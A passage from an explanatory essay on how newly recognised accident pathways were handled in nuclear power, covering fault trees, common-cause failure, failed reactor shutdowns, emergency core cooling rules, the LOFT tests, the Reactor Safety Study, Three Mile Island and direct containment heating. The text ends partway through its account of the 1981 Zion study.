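# How Newly Recognised Accident Pathways Have Been Managed in Emerging Technologies

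## What an accident pathway is and how risk assessments miss one

An accident pathway is a chain of events that leads from a first fault, through the failure of safeguards, to harm. Engineers who build hazardous machinery try to list these pathways in advance, and regulators rely on the list when they decide which designs to license. Sometimes the list omits an important pathway, and nobody notices until the technology is in use or close to it. This has happened with nuclear power reactors, pipelines that carry captured carbon dioxide, lithium-ion batteries on the electricity grid, and genetic engineering. More recently it has happened with mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of the molecules of life, and with AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision. In each case, people had to decide how to respond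 before anyone knew how large the danger was.

Most of the vocabulary for such cases comes from nuclear engineering.

### Faults, safeguards and trees

Suppose the thermostat on a household water heater sticks and the heater keeps heating. This is the initiating fault. A cut-out switch should then break the current, and if it does not, a relief valve should let the pressure out. If both fail, the tank bursts. The switch and the valve are safeguards, which are devices or procedures that stop a fault from becoming an accident.

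An event tree is a diagram that starts from one fault and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails. The heater's tree has three outcomes: the switch works and nothing happens, the valve works and hot water spills on the floor, or neither works and the tank bursts. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as a valve that does not open, to its possible causes. It joins causes with "and" where all must be present and with "or" where any one is enough. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme, and a water heater served as an early teaching example.

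Analysts use fault trees to estimate the probability at each branch of an event tree. If the thermostat sticks once in ten years, and the switch and the valve each fail one time in a hundred, the tank bursts 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 times per year, or once in 100,000 years of use.

A probabilistic risk assessment lists the accident pathways for a whole plant and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to do so in full for power reactors. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what would follow. Only the second and third questions have numerical answers. Engineers call answering the first question hazard identification, and regulators now treat it as a separate task. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted guidance specifically on hazard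 identification for new reactor types, *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2024).

### A reactor that does not shut down

Every power reactor has routine disturbances, such as a pump stopping and cutting off feedwater to the plant's boilers. The protection system then drives control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction, an action called a scram. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the expert committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, asked what would happen if the scram failed after such a disturbance.

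In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, the core keeps producing heat at power after the failure. The steam generators, which carry that heat away, can boil dry in less than two minutes, and the pressure in the reactor then climbs very fast. If operators do nothing, it passes the accepted stress limit between 47 and 100 seconds after the failure, depending on the manufacturer, according to figures collected in the NRC's 2003 review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*. Such pressure could deform the valves that operators would need to inject borated water, the other means of stopping the reaction. Meanwhile, coolant escapes through the relief valves until the core is uncovered.

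Epler's estimate of the frequency needs only one line. Disturbances came about once per reactor per year, and shutdown systems failed about once in a thousand demands. For the 1,000 reactors that the United States might one day build:

1,000 reactors × 1 disturbance per reactor per year × 1/1,000 failures per disturbance = 1 failed shutdown per year

General Electric, one of the four American reactor manufacturers, put the chance of a failed shutdown at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. Wellock reports that all four manufacturers argued that the event was not credible. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, called General Electric's figure "nonsense". It was about 400 billion times smaller than Epler's figure of one in a thousand, which is far too wide a gap to blame on poor data about relays.

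### How independence goes wrong

A gap of that size comes from multiplying small probabilities. Suppose a shutdown system has five devices, any one of which can stop the reactor, and each fails once in a thousand demands. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is (10⁻³)⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, which is close to General Electric's number. The five devices are an illustration, not the company's own calculation.

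Now let one failure in a hundred come from a cause that disables all five devices at once, such as a bad batch of parts. That happens with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per demand. The chance of losing the whole system is then roughly

10⁻¹⁵ + 10⁻⁵

and the first term no longer matters. The system is ten billion times less reliable than the multiplication suggested. A sixth device would shrink the first term to 10⁻¹⁸ and leave the second exactly where it was, so that money spent on more of the same equipment buys almost nothing.

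This is common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Epler's estimate allowed for it, with an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect in mind. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) describes such a defect at the Kahl reactor in Germany. The plastic coating on all the new relays in the reactor's scram circuit had not cured properly, so they could not spring open when the current stopped, and adding more of the same relays would not have made the circuit safer.

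Lewis and colleagues, whom the NRC had asked to review the Reactor Safety Study, noted that a similar problem had turned up at the Monticello plant in the United States. They cited this second case against the objection that one defect in one reactor might be a fluke, since so many rare mishaps are possible that some are bound to occur somewhere.

Engineers also get more warning of an accident when the failures that cause it are independent. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a hundred, its probability is one in a million, but the individual failures happen often enough for engineers to count and correct them long before all three coincide. A shared cause can produce all three at once, without earlier single failures for engineers to learn from.

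Safeguards that share something can fail together, and whether they share anything often depends on their physical layout. Lewis and colleagues compare two aircraft. On the DC-10, the failure of a baggage door buckled the structure between the baggage and passenger compartments, and the hydraulic lines ran along that structure. A Boeing 747 that struck the runway lights at San Francisco lost two of its three hydraulic systems, but the designers had kept the third well apart from the others, and the aircraft landed safely.

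A risk calculation can miss the shared cause of several failures by treating them as independent. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, four relief valves stopped working because the one tank that supplied them all with compressed air had run out. The Reactor Safety Study treated the failures as a matter of chance. Reviewers remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol has a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

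Later experience gives some indication of whose estimate of shutdown failures was closer. In 1983 the automatic emergency shutdown failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. There was no harm because the reactor was running at low power and an operator shut it down by hand 30 seconds later. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then estimated the failure rate at about 200 per million demands. In its 2003 review, after changes to the equipment, the NRC gave a range of 1.8 to 57 per million. The table converts each estimate into the expected time between failed shutdowns in a fleet of 1,000 reactors, assuming one disturbance per reactor per year.

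| Estimate | Failures per demand | One failed shutdown in 1,000 reactors every | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epler, 1969 | 1 in 1,000 | year | Wellock |
| Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 5 weeks to 10 years | Wellock |
| Regulator's staff after Salem, 1983 | 2 in 10,000 | 5 years | NRC |
| Regulator, 2003 | 1.8 to 57 in a million | 18 to 560 years | NRC |
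| General Electric | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 420 billion years | Wellock |

Epler's crude guess allowed for shared causes and was far more accurate than General Electric's precise calculation, which ignored them. Epler was too pessimistic by a factor of about five, if the estimate made after Salem is right, and by more for the improved equipment. General Electric's figure is several hundred million times below even the most favourable end of the modern range.

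### Why no calculation can show that the list is complete

Common-cause failure distorts the odds of a pathway that analysts have already drawn. A pathway that nobody has drawn is a different difficulty, and no arithmetic touches it. Written out, a risk assessment is a sum:

total risk = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

where each f is the frequency of one listed pathway and each c its consequences. A pathway missing from the list contributes zero to the sum. It does not widen the margin of error either, since the analyst works out that margin from the same n terms. The completeness problem is that a risk assessment cannot show that it has listed every pathway.

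In 1953 a General Electric statistician proposed to estimate the odds of a reactor disaster by breaking it into a chain of small malfunctions. According to Bartel, the company gave up within eight months, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the possible paths to failure. Hanauer later gave the same reason, among others, for not relying on such estimates in regulation.

Lewis and colleagues accepted that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete" in drawing event and fault trees, but they thought it superficial to stop there. An assessor does not need to include every pathway, but can try to show with reasonable assurance that the omitted ones are too small to double the total risk. They distinguished two ways an assessment could fall short. Analysts may stop calculating too soon and drop known pathways that together add up to a significant risk, which a rough sum of the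 discarded items can check. They may also lack the insight to think of every important pathway in the first place, which no such sum can check.

Operating experience helps, and some of the reviewers relied on it. They argued that a large unlisted pathway should have produced some warning events in the several hundred reactor-years that had gone by. They concluded that the missing pathways might multiply the estimated risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Others in the group had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up", and one member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be that confident about such a complex system.

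If n reactor-years pass without a particular kind of accident, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its frequency is below about 3/n per reactor-year. During the dispute over failed shutdowns, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff set an informal target of one in ten million for any single accident scenario. A fleet of 1,000 reactors would have to run for about 30,000 years without such an accident to confirm that it met the target. This calculation supports Wellock's description of such goals as unverifiable.

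The lists still have value. Bartel records that Robert Budnitz, one of the 1978 reviewers, said some forty years after the Reactor Safety Study that it had not missed any important accident sequence. That verdict is a little generous, since the reviewers themselves had noted that the study did not find fire to be an important starting point for accidents. It also took decades of reactor operation to reach, and a regulator has to make decisions about a new technology without that experience.

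### Toulouse, Buncefield and what "newly recognised" means

On 21 September 2001 a warehouse of off-specification ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse, killing 30 people and causing €1.5 billion of damage. The worst accident considered in the site's safety reports was a fire in the ammonium nitrate store. Four years later a cloud of petrol vapour exploded at the Buncefield oil depot in England, killing no one but causing £1 billion of damage. The worst case considered for that site was a burning pool of petrol.

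Both kinds of explosion were already known. Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Accident Scenarios*, point out that many severe explosions like the one at Toulouse had occurred decades earlier, and that vapour clouds had exploded at oil depots about once every five years since the mid-1960s. The event tree for Buncefield included petrol leaking, collecting in a pool and catching fire, but it had no branch for petrol cascading from the top of an overfilled tank and breaking into droplets that feed a spreading cloud of vapour.

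In a second study of the two disasters, *Towards a new approach for the identification of atypical accident scenarios*, Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues (2013) blame both the usual methods of hazard identification, which disregard whatever looks least likely, and the assessors, who did not know about related events that could have served as warnings. Even safety experts can overlook a scenario that is familiar to specialists in that kind of explosion.

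A "newly recognised" pathway is one that the accepted assessment had left out or dismissed and that people now take seriously. Some people may already have known about it. The phrase covers three situations.

Some pathways were unknown to everyone. For example, reactor operators began leaving fuel in the core longer to get more energy from it. The fuel assemblies then built up more oxide than anyone had predicted and bent, and in some cases the control rods went in slowly or not all the way. The NRC describes this as a new phenomenon that nobody had considered when the rules on failed shutdowns were being discussed. It was a new way for the accident Epler had described to happen.

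Other pathways are known to specialists but missing from the assessment, as at Toulouse and Buncefield. These omissions are easier to fix, because assessors only have to search the record and include what they find in the analysis. Paltrinieri and colleagues, who call such pathways "unknown knowns", devised a procedure called DyPASI to make assessors do this. Having the record is not enough, since further vapour clouds exploded in Puerto Rico and India in 2009, four years after Buncefield.

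Assessors know about the remaining pathways but judge them not credible and leave them out. This can be sensible. Bartel gives the example of a meteor striking a nuclear plant, which regulators thought possible but did not require designers to guard against, although they did require protection against a loss of outside power. Leaving a pathway out becomes a problem when the grounds for the judgement are bad or nobody can inspect them. The reactor manufacturers knew what a failed shutdown was but dismissed it, and the regulator's own adviser did not believe General Electric's estimate for it.

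The remedy depends on which of these applies. More reading would have helped at Toulouse but not with the bent fuel. When experts have examined a pathway and dismissed it, the useful step is to make them explain their reasoning to someone with no stake in the answer.

### How pathways come to light

Analysis can reveal a pathway before anything has gone wrong. In 1966, experts reviewing plans for two large reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, realised that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment, the building meant to hold in radioactive material. Epler also relied on analysis when he made his argument three years later.

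A test can also reveal an accident pathway when the result is not what engineers expected. Trials at Monticello found faulty relays before the plant began to operate, and its staff corrected the fault immediately. Regulators could then expect to see the problem again, although it had previously seemed peculiar to one German reactor.

The third way a missed pathway gets recognised is through an accident or near-accident. This is the most harmful way, and it tends to end the argument about whether the pathway is real. The dispute had continued for 14 years after Epler's analysis when the scram (emergency shutdown) failed at Salem. In July of the same year, the regulator's staff completed a study concluding that new safety requirements were justified.

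Four questions make it possible to compare cases. How did people recognise the pathway? What did they allow to continue in the meantime, and under what interim measures? What research did they do? What brought closure or kept the issue open? Interim measures are restrictions that apply before research has settled how serious the danger is. Closure is a formal decision, by a stated criterion, that the issue is settled.

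A consultant's analysis identified failed shutdown as an accident pathway, and reactors kept running while experts argued about it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, the Atomic Energy Commission began by studying how a scram could fail and how often, and separately what would happen to the plant if it did. The experts never really resolved their dispute over the failure rate, but the NRC issued a rule in 1984 and cited the uncertainty as a major reason for it.

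The rule required equipment separate from the ordinary shutdown system, so that one defect could not disable both. Pressurised-water reactors had to have an independent way to stop the turbine and start the reserve feedwater pumps, and two of the manufacturers' designs also needed a second scram system. The NRC also urged operators to reduce disturbances. Automatic scrams fell from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to one every two years by the late 1990s, which by itself cut the expected number of failed shutdowns by a factor of eight. The staff's criterion was that failures that could lead to a melted core should occur no more than once per 100,000 reactor-years. In 2003 the NRC judged that all four manufacturers' reactors met this criterion on average, and no shutdown system had failed completely since the rule. It added that narrowing the estimate much further would take many more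 years of operation.

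## Core meltdown in large power reactors, 1966 to 1979

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, because radioactive products in the fuel are still decaying. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 7 per cent of the reactor's full heat output, and operators cannot turn it off. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, pumps must quickly replace the water or the fuel will melt.

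Engineers had known this for years without seeing it as a danger to the public. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), they were confident that a small reactor's containment building would hold even if molten fuel burned through the steel vessel around the core. They could not be as confident about the containment buildings of the larger reactors that utilities began to order in the 1960s.

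The change came quickly. American utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, as Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, report. Many of the new plants were to produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts of electricity, although the industry had operated nothing much above 200. The second reactor planned for Indian Point, near New York City, was to produce 916 megawatts, three times as much as the one already there. Since a nuclear plant turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, the decay heat just after shutdown would be roughly

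916 MW × 3 × 0.07 ≈ 190 MW

and it would still be in the tens of megawatts several hours later. Manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion, and a building's ability to absorb heat and pressure depends partly on its volume. A melted core might therefore burn through the vessel and then through the concrete floor into the ground, which engineers jokingly called the China syndrome. It might also hit water and set off a steam explosion, or give off gases that exploded.

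### The reviews of 1966

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), expected no trouble with the two applications that raised the problem, for reactors at Dresden and Indian Point. Dresden's third reactor was a copy of one the committee had already approved, and the AEC had already accepted the Indian Point site. One member predicted "a very easy time". In June 1966, however, the committee asked Dresden's owner and the reactor's manufacturer, General Electric, what a melted core would do to the plant. Neither had a satisfactory answer, and the committee put both applications on hold.

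General Electric had no way to cope with a melted core and relied on emergency cooling to prevent one. It agreed to add a system that would flood the core with water. Westinghouse, which was to build Indian Point 2, offered a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel to intercept molten fuel, but did not regard it as a proven safeguard and also relied on emergency cooling. The committee approved both plants with the improved cooling. The AEC's staff also told the owners of older reactors, some of which had "virtually no" emergency cooling, to check urgently whether they could withstand a loss of coolant. Construction continued under these interim measures.

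Committee members had agreed to the two permits on the understanding that they would also send the AEC a letter about core melting. Their draft called for a vigorous research programme that would, within about two years, produce more reliable emergency cooling and designs that could survive a meltdown without that cooling. On 8 September 1966 the commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, feared that it would harm the industry, and proposed that a task force study the problem first. The committee agreed, although some members protested that they had voted for the plants because of the letter.

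A month later, two of the 103 fuel assemblies partly melted at Fermi, a small commercial reactor in Michigan, after pieces of zirconium came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Engineers had installed the zirconium as a safety feature, to spread out molten fuel in an accident. No serious release of radioactivity followed, and the reactor's design was too different from Dresden's for the accident to resolve any questions about containment.

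### Stronger containment or more reliable cooling

A simple calculation explains why the finding mattered. Suppose that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, that emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and that the containment, for unrelated reasons, fails one time in 100. A large release of radioactivity would happen once in

10,000 × 100 × 100 = 100 million reactor-years

If the melting core itself breaches the containment, the last factor of 100 disappears and the interval in this illustrative calculation shrinks to a million reactor-years. Engineers could try to restore that factor by designing a containment building that survives a meltdown, or they could make meltdowns much rarer.

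Some members of the advisory committee wanted stronger containment as well as separate and varied safety systems. Clifford Beck, a senior official on the AEC's regulatory staff, defended "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". A containment building does not rely on pumps starting or pipes delivering water within seconds, so a fault that disables the cooling need not weaken it. But nobody had a design that would reliably hold a large molten core, and developing one would add cost and delay while nuclear plants were competing with coal.

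General Electric wanted to make emergency cooling so redundant that designers could assume it would work, and to relax the requirements for containment in return. Wellock quotes one of its executives, Robert Richards, dismissing the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment. The company also argued that regulators concentrated on a few extreme accidents and overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones, which later events confirmed. But its cooling proposal depended on systems that nobody had tested in a reactor accident, and on the kind of redundancy that a common-cause failure can defeat.

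The AEC refused to relax containment in exchange for better cooling, but its task force largely took the industry's side. William Ergen, a reactor safety expert from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the group, which had six members from industry and five from national laboratories and non-profit institutes. Ergen warned the advisory committee that this membership might make the report too optimistic. The task force was supposed to finish in two months but took a year.

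In October 1967 the task force concluded that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, nobody could be certain that the containment would hold. A breach might follow within hours or days. This was the first official public acknowledgement of the danger. The task force also judged existing types of emergency cooling system reliable enough to prevent a meltdown, and recommended more research on them and higher standards for pipes, pumps and valves. It suggested only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could survive a meltdown.

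The AEC published the report without indicating its contents in the press release, and withdrew the report number that would have made it easier to find. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the task force had been too confident about cooling, since existing test data did not cover the subject adequately. The advisory committee complained that it had asked for new designs and received almost none. Even so, the AEC's draft design rules also shifted towards relying on emergency cooling. The 1965 draft required containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin".

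Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, saw how much this changed the case for nuclear power. Advocates could no longer say that the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant. They had to say that a harmful accident was possible but very unlikely, with little evidence of how unlikely.

### Research moves from molten cores to cooling

The AEC was already building a small reactor in Idaho for a Loss-of-Fluid Test, known as LOFT. It originally planned to cut off the coolant, let the core melt and see how much radioactivity escaped. In 1967 the AEC changed the purpose to testing emergency cooling. This followed from the decision to rely on cooling, but the redesign nearly halted construction for two years. Poor management by the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, and the AEC's insistence on strict quality standards caused further delay. In 1964 officials had expected the main test by the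 winter of 1968, but the first test with a working nuclear core did not take place until December 1978.

The AEC also cut its spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors, from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, made the cuts to pay for work on the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses and was the AEC's main goal. Safety research on breeders grew to $7 million in the 1970 fiscal year. The cuts also held back research on what a molten core would do, which the advisory committee had requested for years. The committee complained that the AEC had still not mounted a major effort.

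Few of the people who controlled funding thought the research was urgent. Manufacturers said their designs were safe enough without it. The Bureau of the Budget asked why the research costs should keep growing when the AEC was licensing reactors it had judged safe. The AEC answered that it had so far given most of these plants permission to build but not to operate, and that many safety questions remained open. But each plant built in the meantime added to what it would cost to fix the designs if the research found them unsafe.

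### The semiscale tests

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small experiments to prepare for LOFT. Their model had a core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and they heated the core with electricity instead of nuclear fuel. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept the water out, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The contractor reported "little or no cooling".

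This result did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a power reactor. The model had only one coolant loop, so water that could not enter the core escaped easily through the break. Commercial plants had two to four loops, which gave the water other routes to the core. The channels inside the vessel were also quite different. The result cast more doubt on the calculations than on the reactors, because the methods engineers used to predict accidents had not predicted it. One scientist on the project felt fairly sure that a real core could be flooded, but added that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

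Experiments at Oak Ridge raised doubts about the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes around the fuel. If the tubes swell, they can block the flow of water between them, and if they turn brittle, they can shatter into a heap that water cannot cool. Manufacturers said the tubes would swell by no more than 60 per cent and survive up to 2,700°F. Oak Ridge found that swelling might exceed 100 per cent, and that cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

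Stephen Hanauer, who led the AEC's internal review of these results, soon found that the Idaho tests would be hard to repeat. The contractor had taken the model apart to build a better one, there was no money to reassemble it, and eight of the twelve researchers on the work were due to lose their jobs.

### The cooling rules

The AEC tried to keep the test results inside the agency and did not even tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress. Two committee members heard about the problem while visiting Idaho, and Seaborg then wrote to the committee's chairman. On 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page. Critics called on the AEC to stop issuing new licences and to close the 11 plants then operating, but it did neither.

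On 19 June it issued interim criteria without waiting for Hanauer's group to finish. After a loss of coolant, the cladding had to stay below 2,300°F and cool down before it became brittle, and no more than 1 per cent of it could react with water or steam. Because of the semiscale tests, manufacturers also had to assume that all emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying would be lost, which was a quarter to a third of the supply. Some plants would have to reduce power to comply, by an estimated 2 per cent at Indian Point 2 and 7 or 8 per cent at two reactors in Florida.

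These were real restrictions, and Walker notes that the AEC's staff thought them cautious enough while research continued. Walker still concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. It had more than fifty applications under review, some regions were short of electricity, and congressional hearings were to open three days later.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, called the criteria vague and wanted no new operating licences issued until the matter was resolved. Researchers at Oak Ridge told the AEC privately that the 2,300°F limit might not prevent cladding from becoming brittle in all conditions. In December 1971 the licensing board for Indian Point 2, one of the plants over which the issue had arisen five years earlier, said it did not have enough information to grant an operating licence.

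The AEC then held public hearings to settle the question for all plants together. The hearings opened in January 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule, announced in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and limited oxidation, which makes the metal brittle, to 17 per cent of the cladding wall's thickness. Walker and Wellock describe the changes to the criteria as small but important, and the damage to the AEC's reputation as considerable, since its own experts disagreed in public.

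According to *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis evolution*, a paper on emergency core cooling systems (ECCS), regulators chose these limits as proxies for keeping the core in a shape that water could still cool. They also made a coolable shape a separate requirement, to protect against failures that nobody had foreseen. Early tests supported the limits. Chung and Garde (1979) heated cladding, quenched it with water and struck the surviving tubes with a pendulum, and judged both limits conservative.

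The 1973 rule settled the dispute with a criterion that was easy to state, but only for the fuel then in use. The fuel later changed, and engineers did not yet understand well how new alloys, or fuel kept in the reactor for longer, would behave after a loss of coolant. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) reviewed the hearing records for this reason. In 2014, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a rule, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, to revise the limits because researchers had found new ways for cladding to become brittle.

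### What the LOFT reactor showed

LOFT finally tested emergency cooling with nuclear fuel in December 1978 and May 1979. Its core was half the normal height, and the plant was about one-fiftieth the size of a commercial one. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) reports that each test simulated one of the main pipes carrying water into the reactor breaking completely. The table compares the highest cladding temperatures with the limits.

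| Limit or test | Cladding temperature |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers' claimed safe limit, 1971 | 2,700°F (1,482°C) |
| Interim criteria, 1971 | 2,300°F (1,260°C) |
| Final rule, 1973 | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| LOFT, December 1978 | 961°F (516°C) |
| LOFT, May 1979, at higher power | 1,186°F (641°C) |
| LOFT, June 1982, with early cooling suppressed | 1,479°F (804°C) |

The emergency water reached the core and had covered it again 55 seconds after the break. But it does not explain the low peak temperatures in the first two tests, because the cladding was hottest after about five seconds and had cooled by about eight, before the first emergency water entered at 12. That cooling came from water already in the system. As the flow out of the break slowed, water from the undamaged loop, where the pumps were still running, went down into the vessel and up through the core. The computer predictions had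 missed this flow and overestimated the temperatures.

Experts disagreed about how far this result applied to large reactors. Leach and Linebarger calculated that a full-size plant would cool early in the same way. The OECD LOFT Project (1990), an international group that later took over the test reactor, thought the effect was likely to matter much less in a full-size core. The test of June 1982 was therefore more useful, because researchers chose conditions that prevented the early cooling. The cladding still stayed about 700°F below the limit. Emergency cooling seemed to have a wide margin for a large broken pipe, as its defenders had said without being able to show it. The evidence came more than a decade after the AEC had begun licensing large plants on that assumption.

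### The Reactor Safety Study

During the hearings, the AEC also tried to calculate how likely a meltdown was. A 1957 study had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, and an unpublished 1965 update raised the figure to perhaps 45,000. Neither included a probability that anyone trusted. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to lead the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400. The AEC's general manager hoped that it would "bury" the 1957 study. In May 1973 Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health effects would happen about once in a million reactor-years. The commissioners then told the team to go ahead.

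Rasmussen's team traced the pathways through event trees and fault trees, and its draft of August 1974 put the frequency of a serious accident at one in 17,000 reactor-years, nearly 60 times the earlier estimate. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have one about every 17 years. The team expected most such accidents to do limited harm. Surprisingly, small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that had occupied regulators and researchers since 1966.

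The final version in 1975 met fierce criticism. Wellock lists incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little outside review. Critics objected most to the summary, which compared the risk of reactors with risks such as plane crashes, even though crashes can be counted and the reactor figures came from long chains of uncertain estimates. James Ramey, a commissioner who strongly favoured nuclear power, had added the comparison to the plan with public opinion in mind. In January 1979, after the review by Lewis and colleagues, the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, withdrew part of its support for the report. The critics were right about the summary, but their criticism made it easier to ignore the finding about small leaks.

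### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to let out pressure but then stuck open, and coolant drained out through it. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut the flow back because they did not realise the valve was open and a gauge indicated that the system was nearly full of water. About half of the core melted.

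The Reactor Safety Study had identified the main elements of the Three Mile Island accident (a small leak, a common disturbance that set it off, and human error), but had not foreseen how they would combine. It had mostly considered operators who failed to do something necessary, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island turned down emergency cooling that was working. The accident would have followed the safe branch of an event tree that covered only whether the emergency cooling started. The accident was also unlikely by the study's estimate. If American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, a frequency of one in 17,000 per reactor-year gave a 3 per cent chance of such an accident. The accident does not support that estimate, though one accident cannot prove it wrong.

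Two months later the LOFT team reproduced the misleading gauge reading. They opened a relief valve on the test reactor while the water was hot but the core was producing almost no power. The gauge on the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, read full after 73 seconds and stayed there for more than 20 minutes, although steam had formed elsewhere in the pipes. None of the computer programs predicted the pressure accurately over the whole test. Leach and Linebarger acknowledged that engineers could not yet model small leaks as well as large ones. The NRC's programme then devoted 25 more tests to small leaks and other common or compound failures, according to the OECD LOFT Project.

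An earlier incident, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, could have served as a warning. A relief valve had stuck open there, and operators had also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in time. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, find that all three major nuclear power accidents had such precursors, often at another plant or in another country. After Three Mile Island, the American industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations so that plants could learn from one another's experience, and the NRC began to use the methods of the study it had partly disowned.

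The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and little radioactivity escaped. Engineers could not say with much confidence how close the building had come to failing, because the AEC had moved its research away from molten cores twelve years earlier.

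## Molten fuel ejected under pressure, 1981 to 2000

The steel vessel around the core at Three Mile Island held, although about half the core had melted and the coolant was still under pressure. Engineers had known since 1966 that a melted core could breach the containment building, but they mostly expected this to take hours or days. After the accident they paid more attention to what would happen if a vessel failed at high pressure, because molten fuel spraying out might break the building almost at once.

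### How the heating works

If a plant loses all its electricity, the core can melt while the pipes around it are still intact. Molten fuel and metal at about 2,500°C then collect in the bottom of the vessel until the steel fails. Steam at up to 160 times atmospheric pressure pushes the melt into the reactor cavity, a concrete pit under the vessel. More steam follows, breaking the melt into droplets about a millimetre across and blowing them out of the pit into the building.

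*Resolution of the Direct Containment Heating Issue for All Westinghouse Plants* (Pilch, Allen and Klamerus, 1996) gives four reasons why the pressure in the building then rises. The escaping steam adds to the gas already there, and the droplets heat that gas. Metal in the droplets, including zirconium from the fuel cladding, reacts with steam and oxygen, releasing more heat and producing hydrogen. The hydrogen can then burn. Engineers call this process direct containment heating.

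A containment building that fails early in an accident is much more dangerous than one that fails late, and early failures contribute most to the risk from reactor accidents, according to the NRC's *Severe Accident Research Program Plan Update* (1992). At Surry, a plant in Virginia, the risk of prompt deaths from an early failure was several orders of magnitude higher if the reactor vessel had burst at high pressure than at low pressure, because the spray of molten fuel produces so much fine radioactive dust.

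A rough calculation for Surry shows how serious the heating could be. The NRC's researchers estimated that about 40 tonnes of molten material would leave the vessel. Each kilogram would carry about 1 megajoule of heat, release another as its metal oxidised, and yield a third when the resulting hydrogen burned. If all this energy went into the air of Surry's containment, which has a volume of 50,900 cubic metres, the pressure would rise by about

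0.4 × 40,000 kg × 3 MJ/kg ÷ 50,900 m³ ≈ 0.94 megapascals

or roughly nine atmospheres, where 0.4 is a constant for air. With the pressure already in the building, the total would exceed 1 megapascal. The containment's average estimated failure pressure is 0.97. The calculation ignores every loss of heat, and the purpose of the research that followed was largely to find out how much of the energy would really reach the air.

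### The Zion study and the advice to wait

*Completion of Research to Address Direct Containment Heating Issue* (Thadani, 2000) traces recognition of this pathway to a 1981 probabilistic risk assessment for the Zion plant in Illinois, the first study to consider explicitly what molten fuel would do if high pressure scattered it around the building. Later assessments by the NRC and by utilities ranked the resulting direct containment heating among the important causes of early containment failure in pressurised-water reactors. The NRC had almost no experimental data against which to check its own study's predictions.

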